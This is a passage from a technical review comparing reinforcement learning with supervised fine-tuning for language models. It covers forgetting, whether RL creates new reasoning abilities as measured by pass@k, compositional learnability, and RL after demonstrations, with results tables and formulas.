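Other researchers have tried to narrow the gap by changing the data rather than the loss. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) does this by filtering the supervised fine-tuning examples for models that handle images and text.

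### Forgetting

Training a model on a new task often damages skills it already had. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much damage reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning do. They taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, each separately, and taught a robot model to pick up a can. For every task they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each model's gain on the new task with its scores on unrelated tests. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, using right-or-wrong rewards and no penalty for drifting from the original model, left the old skills almost intact. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but damaged old skills, most severely when the new task was mathematics.

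The text for supervised training again came from other models. DeepSeek-R1 wrote up to 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, and the researchers kept one with the right answer. GPT-4o did the same for chemistry. Both methods therefore used a verifier's judgements, but only GRPO used text written by the model being trained.

Shenfeld and colleagues then made a comparison missing from the card-game study, testing four methods on the chemistry task that differ in where the training answers come from and in whether they also use wrong answers.

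| Source of the answers | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model in training | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Other models | Supervised fine-tuning: more forgetting | SimPO, a relative of DPO: more forgetting |

The method called 1–0 Reinforce is REINFORCE without a baseline, which amounts to rejection fine-tuning with fresh samples. It behaved much like GRPO, so a policy gradient and a supervised method share the advantage. The use of wrong answers doesn't explain that advantage, contrary to what a concurrent paper by Lai and colleagues suggested.

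Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task from those of the original model, measured by KL divergence. For the language models, this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a much smaller experiment, it accounted for 96%, while the total change in the parameters accounted for 34%.

The small experiment is informative because the researchers could choose the training labels freely. A network learned to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Any label of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a picture of a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The researchers measured forgetting by testing it on pictures of clothing, which it had learned to classify earlier. Supervised training that labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1 caused a lot of forgetting. Supervised training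 on the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions caused less forgetting than GRPO did.

Those closest labels follow the success-conditioned policy from the section on proofs. The least forgetting in the experiment therefore came from supervised training on the labels that rejection sampling from the original network would produce.

A lemma in the same paper explains why training on the model's own right answers changes it so little. Among all distributions that contain only right answers, the success-conditioned one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model. For example, if a question has two right answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, conditioning on success raises these to 0.8 and 0.2, a divergence of $\log 4$, or 1.39. Training the model to match a teacher who always writes the second answer leads to a divergence of $\log 20$,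 or 3.00. If the model had originally given the teacher's solution a probability of one in a billion, the divergence would be 20.7.

Shenfeld and colleagues extend the lemma to a theorem that policy gradients converge to the closest fully successful policy. The theorem assumes a class of models with a simple geometry that neural networks don't generally have. It also uses the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, though both directions predicted it well in the digit experiment. The evidence for language models is narrow, since the comparison of four methods used one task and one model with 3 billion parameters.

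### Less forgetting with someone else's text

A different loss can also protect old skills when the training text comes from outside the model. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) borrowed clipping from PPO. Their loss stops pushing up a token's probability once it is 28% above its value in a recent copy of the model. They trained two models on a public collection of long mathematics solutions. The table gives averages over six sets of mathematics problems and seven other tests, including the instruction-following test IFEval.

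| Model and training | Mathematics | Other tests | IFEval alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 38.0% | 59.9% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.0% | 57.9% | 54.4% |
| Clipped fine-tuning | 47.0% | 61.3% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 20.1% | 52.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.8% | 50.5% | 33.5% |
| Clipped fine-tuning | 35.9% | 59.3% | 69.8% |

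Clipping lowered the mathematics score by about one point and prevented most of the decline on the other tests. On the Qwen model, IFEval accounts for about four fifths of the difference between the two kinds of fine-tuning on those other tests, so the result mainly concerns how well the model follows instructions.

Later reinforcement learning did not repair this damage. Further training of the ordinary fine-tuned models with a version of GRPO improved their mathematics but left IFEval scores at 53.9% for Qwen and 31.9% for Llama. The models that had started with clipped fine-tuning kept scores above 70%.

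Adding a penalty on KL divergence to ordinary fine-tuning preserved old skills no better than ordinary fine-tuning alone, which is some evidence against the idea that divergence determines forgetting. However, the penalty may have been too weak to keep the models close to where they started.

### Abilities the original model lacked

The third and most ambitious claim is that reinforcement learning creates new abilities. Game-playing programs have discovered strategies that nobody taught them, and many researchers expected language models to do the same when trained with a verifier. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this claim by giving models many attempts at each problem. If training creates new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the original cannot solve even in hundreds of attempts.

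They measured this with pass@k. To estimate it with little noise, they drew $n$ answers to a problem, counted the $c$ right ones, and computed the chance that a random selection of $k$ contains at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With eight answers, two of them right, the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them in mathematics, programming and questions about images as the number of attempts grew. An original model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version on one set of mathematics problems when each had 128 attempts. The original model with 7 billion parameters solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, including all 19 that its trained version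 solved.

Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning on the hardest problems by hand. The original model had written at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 rarely solved GSM8K problems it got right. They also found that the original model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, which is close to the sharpening described earlier.

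Their results for longer training are more mixed than this conclusion. The table follows Qwen2.5-7B as GRPO trained it on 2,000 competition problems.

| Training steps | New problems of the same kind, pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

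After 150 steps the trained model had lost almost nothing, and on MATH500 it scored a point higher than the original. Yue and colleagues also ran five other algorithms, including PPO and DAPO, and all of them finished slightly above the original model on MATH500 at 256 attempts. The clear losses came later in training, and repetition may be part of the cause, since 450 steps at 128 questions per step go through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Drawing 32 answers per question instead of eight helped somewhat, but the original model still scored higher with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs could reverse the result.

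The test also credits the original model with problems it rarely solves. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but someone who asks once will nearly always get a wrong answer. If training raises the success rate to one half, the model becomes far more useful to that person, though pass@256 rises only from 72% to nearly 100%.

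### The same test for supervised methods

Yue and colleagues did not include rejection fine-tuning in their comparison. The closest evidence is the experiment by Zhu, Xia and colleagues in the previous section, where training only on right answers lowered pass@256 on MATH more than GRPO did. On this evidence, rejection fine-tuning is no more likely than GRPO to create new abilities.

One supervised model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, did pass the test. It learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and solved more problems than its original model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new patterns of reasoning while current reinforcement learning cannot. This reverses the ranking from the card game, but the comparison is confounded in the same way. Because the distilled model learned from a stronger model's text, the experiment shows that a good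 teacher helps but provides little evidence about the supervised loss.

Results from other methods weaken the claim that verifier feedback cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve. In the controlled comparisons, MaxRL and NOPO generally beat the original model when given many attempts, and neither used a teacher. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found therefore seems to depend on the algorithm and the length of training. The dispute continued with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), which reached the opposite conclusion from Yue and colleagues.

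### When verdicts can teach a chain of steps

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A model may already be able to perform every step of a solution but almost never combine them. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) studies this case mathematically. The model it analyzes has a fixed set of skills and selects one at each step to produce the next token. Training can change which skills it selects but not the skills themselves, and the verifier checks only the final result.

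Whether training strengthens a choice depends on what they call the task-advantage ratio:

$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb{P}(\text{right answer}\mid\text{the model uses this skill at this step})}{\mathbb{P}(\text{right answer}\mid\text{it uses a different one})}$$

A ratio above 1 makes the skill more likely at that step, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. In the earlier example, where "but" led to 47 in 70% of cases and "so" in 10%, the ratio for "but" is 7, so training strongly favours it. If the correct skill has a clear advantage at every step, the number of updates needed to learn the whole chain grows with the square of the chain's length.

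Without that advantage, training can take exponentially long or settle on a wrong chain. Suppose the model handles the later steps of a yes-or-no question so badly that it is right half the time whatever it does first. The correct first step then has a ratio of 1, and the average update doesn't favour it. A better original model would complete the later steps more reliably, which would give the correct first step an advantage. Whether a problem is learnable can therefore depend on the original model.

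This theory allows for a kind of novelty that pass@k can miss. If the model picks the correct skill 30% of the time at each of ten steps, it gets all ten right about once in 170,000 attempts. It may still reach the right answer more often by flawed routes, and training on those successes can strengthen the correct steps one by one. The trained model would then use a method that the original almost never used, on a problem already counted as solved under pass@256. This doesn't conflict with Brun and Sun's theorem that repeated conditioning is limited to actions the first policy already takes, since the original model already took each correct step some of the time.

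In Barzilai and colleagues' training rule, the model keeps answering until the verifier accepts an answer, and the update then raises the log-probability of that answer. Rejected answers don't affect the update. By Davis and Recht's analysis, this rule performs gradient ascent on the logarithm of the pass rate, as rejection fine-tuning approximately does. So although Barzilai and colleagues present their theory as being about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it gives no reason to think that learning new combinations requires more than training on right answers.

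### Reinforcement learning after demonstrations

Developers often use demonstrations first and reinforcement learning afterwards, so they may care most about what the second stage adds. Sagtani and Garg (2026) measured this in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using a synthetic benchmark about diagnosing faults in AI model training. Each task presents a broken configuration with log excerpts, and a program gives partial credit for the diagnosis and the corrections. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,200 demonstrations, then trained it for 60 steps with GRPO. They fixed their main tests and the wording of possible conclusions before the full run.

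| Training | Hard tasks, average score | Tasks with changed wording and fault types, average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| GRPO alone | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 83.0 | 85.8 |

The main tests covered the tasks that require calculation or involve interacting faults. In these tests, GRPO raised the fine-tuned model's score on the hard set by 0.22 points (95% confidence interval −0.06 to +0.51), which Sagtani and Garg describe as no detectable gain. It raised the score on the changed tasks by 0.33 points (interval +0.02 to +0.68), which they describe as "modest but measurable".

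They suggest that GRPO had little to learn from because the fine-tuned model kept making the same mistakes. On more than half of the hard tasks the model had not mastered, three separate answers got identical scores. GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical scores, even when every answer earns partial credit.

The experiment was also very small. Its 60 steps of 16 questions covered 960 questions, less than one pass through the training set, and produced 7,680 answers, fewer than Chen and colleagues generated in a single round. There was only one training run of each kind, so the confidence intervals reflect variation between tasks but not between runs, and variation between runs could easily exceed a third of a point.

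The benchmark also favoured demonstrations, which were perfect answers from the program that generated the tasks. Few real problems come with such answers. The demonstrations left GRPO at most about 17 points to gain on the hard set. Sagtani and Garg acknowledge that a larger model, a longer run or weaker demonstrations could change the result in either direction. They also did not fine-tune the supervised model further on its own high-scoring answers, so even the small gain on the changed tasks might not require reinforcement learning.
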